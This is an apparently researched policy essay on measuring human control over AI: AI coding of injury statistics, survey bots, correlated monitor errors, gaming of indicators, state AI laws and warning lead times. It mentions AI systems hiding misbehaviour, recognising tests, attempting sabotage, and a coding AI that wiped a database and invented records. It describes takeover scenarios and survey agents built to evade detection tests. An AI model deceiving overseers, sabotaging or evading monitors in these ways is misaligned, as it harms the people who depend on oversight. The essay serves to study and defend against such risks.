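American figures on workplace injuries show how much of this work machines already do. Each year, employers send the US Bureau of Labor Statistics more than 200,000 short descriptions of injuries and illnesses. *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024) gives the example of a sanitation worker who slipped on the wet floor while mopping a gym and broke an arm. Before anyone can count this accident with similar ones, a person or a program has to turn the description into codes for occupation, type of injury, part of the body, event and the object that caused the harm.

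In 2014 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' software assigned 26 per cent of occupation codes and none of the other types of code, according to the Bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*. By 2022 it was assigning between 83 and 95 per cent of each of six types of code, and in 2023 between 72 and 89 per cent. Since 2021 the software has been based on an open-source language model whose training data included unfiltered text from the internet. Oh says that accounting for any biases inherited from that model is a current challenge.

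An accident passes through five stages on its way to a published figure, and AI can enter at each of them:

1. Reporting: the employer describes what happened, perhaps with a chatbot's help. US agencies are also trying out AI for designing and translating surveys, according to NISS's *AI Day for Federal Statistics 2026 Highlights Expanding Role of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
2. Classification: software assigns most of the codes.
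3. Cleaning: staff look for missing or inconsistent entries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has described using language models to help with this by comparing records.
4. Analysis: economists look for trends. The projects that NISS lists include AI for employment projections.
5. Summary: a journalist or minister reads the result, increasingly through a chatbot. OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) warns that the period a figure covers, or a note on how statisticians produced it, can get lost on the way.

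Small errors add up over these stages. If each stage handled 98 per cent of accidents correctly, independently of the others, only about 90 per cent would get through all five without a mistake.

Other countries' statistical offices use AI too, but it is hard to tell how much. AIML4OS's *WP4 Survey 1 Results* reports that 26 of 29 institutions surveyed, mostly European, used machine learning in some form, but only ten of those 26 had rules specific to it. *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026), from Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, describes AI use in official statistics as limited and mainly confined to research, testing and administrative support. Both findings can be true, because an office with one small pilot project counts as a user. The regulator also found that nobody has an overall view of how much AI the British system uses, so nobody could say which British statistics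 would stop without it.

### Surveys that machines answer

AI can also corrupt data as it is collected, by posing as a person. This matters for several proposed indicators, such as surveys that ask people whether they feel disempowered.

For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built an AI agent that completes online surveys. For each survey, the agent received a made-up identity, including age, income, education and home state, and kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent. Westwood gave it 20 standard questions designed to catch bots and careless people, 300 times each. The agent made ten mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 per cent.

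Westwood then calculated that adding between 10 and 52 such fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election. The polls had an average of 1,599 respondents. The agent could also distort research without being told to. When Westwood repeated a well-known experiment on whether people would support an American strike on another country, the agent correctly guessed the purpose of the study in 85 per cent of trials when the country was a democracy and 96 per cent when it was not. An AI respondent might likewise guess that a survey was looking for signs of disempowerment, and give answers that suggest it.

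Critics replied that completing a survey is much easier than getting into one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, pointed out that the better survey platforms verify identities and track respondents over time, and that Westwood had not shown that an agent could pass those checks. One of the critics works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection is fair. Westwood accepted that polls that choose respondents by random telephone number or address are probably immune.

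The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that caught AI agents but rarely flagged humans. They then ran the survey on seven online platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on a service using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4 per cent of the people tested in person. Some of the online respondents who failed may have been humans who pasted in answers.

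These results suggest that a well-run platform can still keep most agents out. But Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert who knew all their tests to build an agent that could evade them. The tests never detected the finished agent, though it cost $6.23 per survey, far more than the $1 that participants earned. That price should deter people who use agents to make money, but it would not deter someone who wanted to change the result. The 52 fake respondents in Westwood's calculation would cost about $324, though the person would still have to get them accepted.

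Detection tests are also less useful against people who take a survey themselves but get AI to write some of the answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. The paper treats this as a warning sign, but copying a question doesn't prove that someone used AI to answer it.

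Government surveys are less exposed to distortion by AI when officials choose the respondents. The US Labor Department has had little data of its own on AI use and has relied on data shared by AI companies, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). FedScoop (2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics will start asking Americans about their use of AI in January 2027. Their answers should provide a check on the companies' figures.

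### Mistakes, shared mistakes and distortion

AI can spoil an indicator through ordinary error, shared error or deliberate distortion.

An ordinary error is one that another competent monitor would probably catch. Oh gives the example of software that has to distinguish "a man fell on a car" from "a car fell on a man". Such errors matter less if they are rare and are spread evenly across the data.

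A shared error happens when a monitor makes the same mistake as the system it monitors, or as another monitor. It is most likely when both use the same model. In Anthropic's study of how much freedom people give its agents, for example, Claude classified the actions of agents built on Claude. If Claude tended to overlook a certain kind of risk, it might take that risk as an agent and then fail to report it as a monitor.

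An AI system's operator, or the system itself, can deliberately distort the data. In one of Westwood's experiments, a single sentence telling the agent never to be negative about China cut the share of answers naming China as America's main military rival from 86 to 12 per cent. Each answer still looked plausible. Companies and governments can also misreport figures without AI. Recent models can show signs of recognising when people are testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Chan and colleagues warn that if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour, researchers may struggle to tell whether safety is improving.

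### Two monitors with one blind spot

Suppose the port with the AI scheduler uses two AI monitors to look for dangerous plans, and each misses 10 per cent of them. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same plan only 1 per cent of the time. If they have exactly the same blind spot, both will miss it 10 per cent of the time, and the second monitor adds nothing. In general,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p),$$

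where $p$ is the share of dangerous plans that each monitor misses and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. With $p$ at 0.1 and $\rho$ at 0.5, both miss 5.5 per cent. Out of 1,000 dangerous plans, the port would therefore overlook 10 if the misses were independent, 55 if they were moderately correlated and 100 if they were identical. The managers would see two monitors in agreement in all three cases.

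The miss rate could be higher than 10 per cent if a monitor uses the same model as the scheduler. The 10 per cent figure might come from a test on human planners' mistakes. But the scheduler's own mistakes are plans that its model rated as good, and a monitor based on that model may rate them as good too. The port should therefore test its monitors on mistakes the scheduler has made.

There is good evidence that copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten AI agents running on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. As a group they were right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than one agent alone (70.2 per cent).

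Different models share errors as well. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when different companies had made them. When models graded other models, they overrated those less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it themselves.

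*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations probably overstate the problem, because two forecasters who knew nothing and put every event at 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had never shared any information.

A similar objection applies to much of this research. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that two models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. When they allowed for difficulty, most of the apparent correlation between models disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But their method can also hide real shared errors. When they applied it to OpenAI's models alone, it found almost no shared error, because it treated any question that all those models got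 wrong as hard. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right.

The remedy depends on why both monitors miss a dangerous plan, although the plan is equally dangerous to the port whatever the reason. If the monitors share a blind spot because developers trained them similarly, a monitor trained differently could help. If some dangers are hard to see in a written plan, the port needs a different kind of evidence, such as reports from someone watching the cranes.

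### How many key statistics could people still produce?

The share of key statistics that people could still produce or check without AI can itself be an indicator. It measures whether people could notice that something is wrong, which is the first condition for regaining control. It is also a leading indicator, because it can fall for years before anyone publishes a wrong figure.

Suppose a statistical office has 20 key statistics. Its staff sort them into three groups, and do so again five years later.

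| Without AI, staff could... | First year | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the statistic on time | 14 | 5 |
| Only check it, by examining a sample | 4 | 6 |
| Do neither | 2 | 9 |
| Share they could produce | 70% | 25% |
| Share they could produce or check | 90% | 55% |

Both shares are worth publishing because checking figures takes far less work than producing them. If a trained coder needed five minutes for each accident description, coding 200,000 by hand would take about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for ten people. Checking 3,000 of them would take 250 hours, so an office that no longer had the staff to produce its injury figures by hand could still easily check them.

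The list of statistics needs to stay fixed, or the office could raise its score by adding easy ones. It should start with the figures people would need to decide whether to switch off an AI system, such as accidents, power cuts and hospital deaths. Managers may overestimate what their staff can do, so an auditor could pick one statistic at random each year and ask staff to produce it without AI by the usual deadline.

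No statistical office appears to publish this share, but the figures on injury coding give a hint for one American statistic. In 2020 the software assigned between 50 and 73 per cent of codes, depending on the type, which was a sharp fall from the year before, so people must have assigned many more. The Bureau evidently still had staff who could do the work. In Britain the share is probably high, because AI mostly isn't yet part of routine production, so this is a good time to record a baseline.

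### What would independent checks cost?

The easiest check is for people to classify a random sample of cases by hand without seeing the machine's answers. If they examine 300 cases and find no machine errors, the error rate is probably below about 1 per cent, because a rate of 1 per cent would produce at least one error in 300 cases about 95 per cent of the time. At five minutes a case, this takes 25 hours. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 cases and 250 hours.

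Checking the software's work by hand only works if people agree on the right answer. Measure (2017), in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*, reports that when expert coders at the Bureau independently coded the same 1,000 cases, pairs of coders agreed only 70.4 per cent of the time on average. A hand check would therefore find many disagreements even if the software were as good as an expert. The office would need several people to code each case and discuss any they disagreed on, which would multiply the cost.

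Random samples are also poor at finding rare failures. Suppose an AI monitor reads 100,000 incident reports, of which 1,000 are serious. It correctly flags 900 and misses 100. If inspectors check 300 of the 99,100 reports it didn't flag, there is a 74 per cent chance that they will find none of the missed cases. Finding none would show only that fewer than about 1 per cent of the unflagged reports are serious, which could still mean almost 1,000 missed cases. Planting known serious reports would be a much better test. Inspectors could also concentrate on reports where mistakes are most likely, such as those involving the same AI model as the monitor.

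Physical measurements can catch errors that reading reports would miss. Someone counting ships from the quay can check the port software's report that 40 left on Monday, and a power meter can confirm a shutdown. But meters and inspectors cost money, and no instrument can measure whether an official gave a benefit claim proper thought.

Paper records are useful because nobody can alter thousands of them at once. A crane operator could write down each near miss by hand, and an auditor could compare a few weeks of these notes with the official count. But paper is slow to search, and the notes aren't independent if the operator copies them from a screen. The equivalent for surveys is face-to-face interviews. *Public opinion trends in American society* describes concern about AI respondents as virtually non-existent in surveys done this way, but sending interviewers to people's homes costs far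 more than posting a questionnaire online.

Buying a second monitor from another supplier may double the cost but catch few extra mistakes. Before buying it, the port could test both monitors on the same 200 known mistakes. If each missed 20, and 15 of those were the same, adding the second monitor would cut the share missed only from 10 to 7.5 per cent. A simple rule, such as an alarm that sounds whenever a plan puts two ships too close together, might catch more of the mistakes the first monitor misses because it works in a very different way.

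All these checks need people who understand the subject well enough to recognise a strange result. Statistical offices would have to keep paying analysts whose work the AI could do faster, and give them enough regular practice to maintain their skills. To guard against automation bias, the analysts should make their own estimates before they see the AI's.

### Does AI still improve monitoring overall?

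The strongest argument against keeping so much human work is that AI makes monitoring faster and broader. A US government health institute adopted an algorithm that codes injury descriptions in hours or a day, which used to take up to a year, according to Route Fifty's *Automation, crowdsourcing add up to winning algorithm* (2020). In 2025 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration used AI to code the accident descriptions it collects from employers, which it had never done before, according to the National Demolition Association's *OSHA Releases 2023 Injury and Illness Data with Standardized Codes* (2025). Even Bollinger and colleagues, who study how to detect loss of control, used AI to help transcribe their expert interviews and identify themes.

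Suppose 100 serious incidents are hidden in a large pile of reports. Inspectors who can read only 5 per cent of the pile would find about five of them, while an AI monitor that misses one in ten would find 90. A regulator that refused to use AI would miss far more incidents and learn about the others later. Machines can also be more consistent than people. At the Bureau, people in different regions had been coding similar accidents differently.

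But a regulator can get most of these benefits and still keep a small independent check. Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* describes how the Bureau of Labor Statistics already does something similar. The Bureau sends people the cases its software codes with the least confidence, and holds back a sample to keep reassessing the software.

The claim that AI is more accurate also depends on human work. The Bureau's software was trained on more than 1.3 million coded cases, and Measure acknowledged that there was no simple way to find and correct the errors in them. Whenever statisticians revise a classification, somebody has to decide how the new codes apply before anyone can judge whether a machine is using them correctly. An office that stopped coding by hand could keep quoting its last accuracy figure for years, with no way of knowing whether it was still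 correct.

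## Who could collect the figures credibly, and who could game them?

Even careful statisticians will publish bad figures if the organisations they measure send them false data. Data for most of the proposed indicators would come from companies, government agencies and service operators that stand to gain or lose from the result. Little depends on the readings yet, but once a regulator ties a fine or a contract to an indicator, people will look for ways to improve its reading, including ways that do not help preserve the option to regain control.

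### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments rely on them to control the economy. People now use "Goodhart's law" to mean more broadly that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose a country has 100 water utilities, and 60 of them could restore supply without AI in time. While there is no penalty for being unready, all 100 report truthfully to the regulator. The government then starts fining utilities that aren't ready. Of the 40 that aren't, 20 write a more impressive plan and declare themselves ready. The national figure rises from 60 to 80 per cent, although no town is any safer, and a quarter of the utilities that claim to be ready are not.

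The 20 utilities that still admit to being unready are as believable as before, because no utility would risk a fine by pretending to be less prepared than it is. Reports that go against the reporter's own interest remain mostly reliable even when there is pressure to misreport.

A measure can also become less useful without anyone lying. AI developers train models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain, so scores are a poor guide to how models compare on other work. Similarly, a utility could train its crew for the one pump failure that the regulator always simulates and leave the crew unprepared for any other.

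### Who gains from a false reading?

AI companies can gain from figures that overstate or understate human control. They want customers and investors to think their systems are highly capable, and regulators to think people are firmly in charge. Chan and colleagues point out that an experiment comparing AI working alone with teams of people and AI could embarrass a company whatever the result. If the teams did much better, the company's advertising for autonomous agents would look weak. If AI did better alone, the public might worry about unemployment or runaway progress.

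Companies are also most reluctant to share the figures that reveal most about human oversight. Chan and colleagues rate benchmark scores and staff surveys as low in sensitivity, but data on the use of AI in high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive. Voluntary reporting would therefore probably produce very little data on whether people or AI systems are making the decisions, even if it produced plenty on AI capabilities.

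Outside measurements don't always match a company's own. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress think tank, notes that Anthropic's benchmarking suggested its models were improving faster than before, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. METR's later assessment, though heavily redacted, also found an acceleration at Anthropic, so the mismatch is not evidence that the company exaggerated. But a government with only one of the two sources in August would not have known that they disagreed.

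Public bodies have their own reasons to mislead. An agency can avoid lawsuits and awkward questions by reporting that a person reviews every benefit decision. A government may want to hide from both voters and hostile states that its ports can no longer be run by hand.

Campaigners and firms that sell security products can gain from alarm. Stix and colleagues warn that without a usable definition of loss of control, people may raise false alarms over lesser incidents and also miss real early warnings. A campaign group that began counting every chatbot outage as a loss of control could raise its annual total from 50 to 500 even if incidents were no more frequent. The people who collect the figures therefore need to be independent of AI's critics as well as the industry.

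### How each measure could be gamed

| Measure | A way to game it | A check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence of essential services | Buy the AI's output from a contractor and report that the service uses no AI | Test the whole supply chain behind each function |
| Shutdown exercise | Leave test servers off the list of running copies | Outsiders start harmless copies of their own |
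| Fallback exercise | Rehearse the drill for weeks with the best staff | An inspector picks the day and the shift |
| AI's need for human labour | Move repair staff to a supplier, so that the data centre appears to need fewer people | Count hours of work across all suppliers |
| Human steering of AI research | Record an AI system's proposal as a manager's idea | Compare the decision with earlier drafts and agent logs |
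| Decisions without meaningful human review | Hire nominal reviewers who approve everything | Seeded-error tests |
| Concentration of decision-making power | Keep an all-human board that only sees options chosen by AI | Ask staff for their own options first |

Relabelling decisions may be the easiest way to game the figures. Suppose an agency makes 20,000 equally weighted decisions a year and leaves 10,000 of them to AI without review, so its delegated-decision share is 50 per cent. It then renames 6,000 of those decisions "recommendations" and has a clerk approve each one in two seconds. If the auditors count the clerk's approval as review, the share falls to 20 per cent, though the software still decides the same cases.

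Incident counts have the opposite problem, because they can make honest organisations look worse. Suppose one AI company's systems attempt sabotage 50 times and its monitors catch 40. A rival's systems attempt it 100 times, but the rival hardly looks and catches five. The first company would report eight times as many incidents despite having half as many. If regulators or newspapers ranked companies by the count, the easiest way to improve a ranking would be to stop looking for sabotage. Companies should have to publish the share of planted sabotage attempts that their monitors catch alongside the number of real attempts they catch.

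### Making a false reading expensive

An operator that cares only about money will fake a result if

$$f + pF < c,$$

where $f$ is the cost of faking it, $p$ is the chance that inspectors notice, $F$ is the fine, and $c$ is the cost of achieving the result honestly.

Suppose a water utility would have to spend $2 million a year to keep crews who can run the plant by hand. It could instead falsify training records for $50,000 a year, with a 10 per cent chance that inspectors would notice and fine it $1 million. Faking would then cost an average of $150,000 a year. A $20 million fine would raise that to $2.05 million, slightly more than keeping the crews, but few governments would want to bankrupt a town's water supplier.

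A better way is to make faking harder. An inspector could arrive without warning, choose a shift, and ask whoever is on duty to run the works by hand for 12 hours while the AI stands by in case of danger. To be sure of passing, the utility would need a capable crew on duty day and night, which is what the regulator wanted. Paper records are easier to fake because a false one takes little more effort to produce than a true one.

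It also helps to use several measures that are hard to fake together. An agency could raise its review rate by appointing reviewers who barely check the work, but deliberately planted errors would show how little they catch. Regulators can likewise compare what a company tells different audiences. If a company tells investors that agents do most of its research and then tells a regulator that people do, it would have to explain the contradiction, and it can face legal penalties for misleading either.

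### Five ways to collect the figures

| Method | Access | Independence | Cost | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Complete, but the organisation chooses what to share | None | Low | The organisation keeps what it likes private |
| Statutory report | Limited to what the law asks for | Low, though lying can bring a fine | Low to moderate | The law can restrict who sees the report |
| Independent audit | Broad, if a law or contract grants it | Moderate, because the organisation usually pays | High | Auditors can read secrets and publish a summary |
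| Inspection | Broad, if inspectors may enter and choose cases | High for private firms, lower when a government inspects itself | High | Inspectors can hold security clearances |
| Physical observation | Narrow, such as power use or ships leaving port | High | Varies widely | Needs few confidential records |

The best way to collect a figure depends on what it measures. For example, only insiders know whether an AI system wrote the options a minister chose from, so a regulator has to start with their reports. The cheapest credible arrangement is probably to make every organisation report and to inspect a random sample thoroughly.

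Outsiders can already collect some of these figures. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent researchers estimate the number of AI researchers at each company from public sources such as LinkedIn, and estimate how companies divide their computing power. Fist and colleagues want a consortium of government and industry to develop ways to verify claims about AI, including a fully verifiable data centre. They also want American intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor computing power without anyone else's cooperation. If these methods worked, physical observation could become useful for more of the indicators.

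### What will current law produce?

Three American states have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and all three laws rely mainly on companies reporting on themselves. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois won't require published safety frameworks or audits until 2028.

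The laws in California, New York and Illinois put most duties on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. These companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also give the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in the other two states.

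The definitions exclude most of what the proposed indicators would measure. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a thousand services slowly losing the staff who could run them by hand would not count. Loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception can count without an injury, but only if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke deception. The coding AI that wiped a production database and invented user records would probably not have qualified, because nobody was hurt and it misled its users, not its developer.

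The computing threshold could also leave out important models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that training compute has become a weaker guide to capability, partly because developers now rely on methods such as distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. The state laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold, but they don't mention the computing power used to generate synthetic training data. A company could therefore build a very capable model below the threshold, whether or not it was trying to avoid the law. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders could verify which models are covered.

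California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. A company that promised monthly shutdown drills would risk a fine if it skipped one, while one that promised to "rehearse as appropriate" would be fairly safe. The fine is also small, at no more than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

Illinois goes furthest, because from 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls in detail. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may be lenient to win the contract again the next year. The developer can also make auditors work on its premises and restrict the notes they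 take.

The audit covers compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and reporting, so a company could pass even if it has never tested whether its staff can work without AI. The state receives only a redacted report, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version.

Legislators elsewhere considered audits and dropped them. An earlier version of California's bill would have required audits starting in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final law also left them out. Suitable auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while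 safety researchers may have no auditing experience or be too close to the companies.

Stix and colleagues explain that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a systemic risk that the companies it covers must assess and mitigate. That should produce more risk assessments, but the duty falls on the companies that provide the models, and the code doesn't require a hospital or a port to find out whether it could manage without those models.

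| Proposed indicator | Closest duty in the three state laws |
|---|---|
| Misbehaviour by AI systems | Incident reports, mostly for cases involving injury or catastrophic risk |
| Dependence of essential services | None |
| Results of shutdown exercises | Large developers describe how they respond to incidents, but need not report a drill |
| Results of fallback exercises | None |
| AI's need for human labour | None |
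| Human steering of AI research | Summaries of assessed catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Decisions without meaningful human review | None |
| Concentration of decision-making power | New York and Illinois make privately held developers name owners of 5 per cent or more |
| Statistics people could produce without AI | None |

An older California law also requires an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use. Like other governments' registers, this inventory lists systems rather than decisions.

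New York could fill some of the gaps without passing another law. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (2026), the state's new AI office may consider additional reporting requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. For example, it could ask AI developers for the results of shutdown drills. Water companies and hospitals would need rules from their own regulators, because the RAISE Act applies to developers.

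### Secrecy and public checking

A published list of ports that can't work without AI would show anyone planning an attack which ports to disrupt and how long each could hold out. But if only ministers saw the list, they could announce that the country was well prepared and nobody could contradict them.

The three state laws exempt incident reports and internal risk summaries from public records requests. The California Legislature justified this by finding that releasing the documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The public will instead get annual reports with anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

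Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments collect some of the more sensitive metrics confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. But if only two companies report, each can work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total. An average can also hide the worst case. If four companies miss five defects in every 1,000 AI-written changes and a fifth misses 25, the average is nine, which may not worry anyone. Publishing how many companies exceed an agreed limit would be more useful. A government could do the same for essential services, for example by reporting that 31 of 40 ports could run for a week without AI, but not naming the other nine.

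Secrecy may protect those nine less than officials hope, because an attacker can learn from public budgets and job advertisements that a port has stopped hiring planners. Regulators should therefore keep secret only the details that would really help an attacker, such as which pump fails first, and publish them once the operator has fixed the weakness.

For the rest, the public would have to trust inspectors who have full access but can disclose little of what they see. The inspectors could publish how many sites they tested, how many passed, and whether anyone refused them access. Illinois and California already require similar disclosure from companies, which must describe what kind of information they redacted from a published document and why, as far as they safely can. The inspectors would be more credible if parliament appointed them for fixed terms, so that a minister couldn't dismiss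 them over a bad result.

Employees are another check, because they know when a drill was staged. California's new protections for staff who report serious dangers from AI cover only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A programmer who noticed that colleagues were approving AI-written code without reading it might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. MultiState reports that New York's final act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

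### Collecting baselines early

Suppose a regulator tests a port for the first time in 2031 and finds that its staff can handle only half the traffic without AI. Without an earlier result, nobody could tell whether the staff could have handled all of it five years before or had never been able to handle more than half.

A baseline also requires inspectors who can judge the work, and they will be easiest to find while some planners still do the job by hand.

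Outsiders may also lose access to AI companies. Much outside scrutiny depends on a company's consent, which it can withdraw when the findings become inconvenient. A government that comes to rely on a supplier's AI to collect taxes may hesitate to send inspectors to that supplier.

Even the existing legal powers may not last. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the law is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace differing state rules with a national standard. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating equivalent duties, the reports could stop after a year or two.

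Organisations are most likely to report an honest baseline before they know what will depend on it. Suppose a government plans to make every utility keep at least 80 per cent of its original capacity to run without AI. A utility whose staff can do 90 per cent of the work without AI would have to stay at 72 per cent or higher, but if it reported a baseline of 60 per cent, it could fall to 48. Regulators should therefore use outside inspectors to take the first readings, and do so before announcing any such rule. They could also leave copies with auditors in another country, who could publish the original figures if anyone later changed them.

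## Which indicators would warn early enough to act?

An honest figure can still arrive too late. For an indicator to help, people have to collect it, interpret it, decide what to do and do it before the option to regain control closes:

$$T_{\text{collect}} + T_{\text{interpret}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{act}} < T_{\text{left}},$$

where $T_{\text{left}}$ is the time between the change that the indicator picks up and the closing of the option.

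Suppose the port with the AI scheduler counts its trained planners once a year, and the number falls dangerously low just after a count. The port may wait 12 months for the next count, 2 months for someone to analyse it and 4 months for the board to find the money. Training replacements takes another 18 months, for a total of 36. If the last planners able to teach the job retire in 30 months, the warning comes six months too late. Counting every three months would cut the total to 27 months, which is soon enough. Keeping the yearly count but analysing it in a day would only cut the total to about 34 months, which is still too long.

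The port can measure how long everything on the left side of the inequality takes, and it knows roughly when its planners will retire, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how long humanity has left to regain control over AI.

### Could the option close before the economy speeds up?

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that the point of no return could come years before the faster economic growth that many forecasters expect from advanced AI. Both would result from AI capabilities, but perhaps from different ones, and each would follow after its own delay. For example, AI that can do most jobs might appear in 2030 and take six years to spread through the economy, while AI that can capture a government might appear in 2032 and take one year to do so. The point of no return would then come in 2033 and the growth in 2036.

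Kokotajlo listed several ways this could happen:

- AI improves so fast that it can take over before companies have put it to much use.
- AI becomes good at politics or war while it is still too expensive for ordinary work. A system that costs a million dollars a day could advise a political faction, but it couldn't replace a shop assistant.
- A misaligned AI persuades officials to ignore the few people who object to it, which would be far easier than conquering anything.
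- A company or government that dismisses the risks uses weaker AI to win the argument.
- Rival powers keep their best AI secret instead of selling it.
- AI persuasion tools damage public reasoning so badly that people can no longer solve the problem.

He reasoned correctly that the more such scenarios there are, the more likely it is that at least one comes true before growth picks up. But he gave no probabilities, and if six scenarios each had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one coming true would be at most 6 per cent. He also said that his arguments were not conclusive and that growth might come first.

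One objection is that AI offers many more ways to make money than to cause a point of no return, so some extra economic growth should come first. In the version published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo replied that growth might not speed up until AI had automated an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30 per cent, and that those tasks might already include enough to cause a point of no return.

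Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth didn't really take off until about 1850. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objected that growth was already fast by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39 per cent a year between 1500 and 1700, and the world's growth rate doubled too. Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent supported his argument less than he had thought, and that output in the most advanced countries was a better measure than world output.

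The exchange also suggests that people would be slow to draw conclusions from growth figures. The commenter accepted a scenario in which American output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven, and observers recognise a new era only at the end of those seven years. Kokotajlo added that respectable economists might call it catch-up growth until about the fifth year.

In another comment, Matthew Barnett cited economic research which found that technologies such as the electric dynamo can reduce output at first, because companies have to reorganise to use them. In a later review of the essay, however, Kokotajlo reported that the AI researcher Paul Christiano still expected growth to come first, because companies could develop and sell AI products much faster than earlier technologies. Either could be right, so ordinary growth figures, like the flat readings on Stanford's tracker, are weak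 evidence that there is plenty of time.

Kokotajlo considers the market value of leading AI companies a better guide, since investors look ahead. Share prices are also available every day. But investors estimate profits, and a company could become very valuable even if its customers could manage without it.

### How quickly do figures go out of date?

If a quantity doubles every $T$ months, a figure that is $d$ months old understates it by a factor of $2^{d/T}$. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability, such as 50%. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate,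 a figure 3 months old is too low by a factor of about 1.8, one 12 months old by about 10, and one from a survey two years ago by about 100.

The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent. If the current doubling time is off by up to that much, a year-old estimate would be too low by a factor of between 8 and 13. Individual estimates could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is only about four months of progress at the current rate. A regulator would therefore gain more from replacing a year-old estimate than from measuring the old one perfectly.

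A tenfold rise in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress, depending on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

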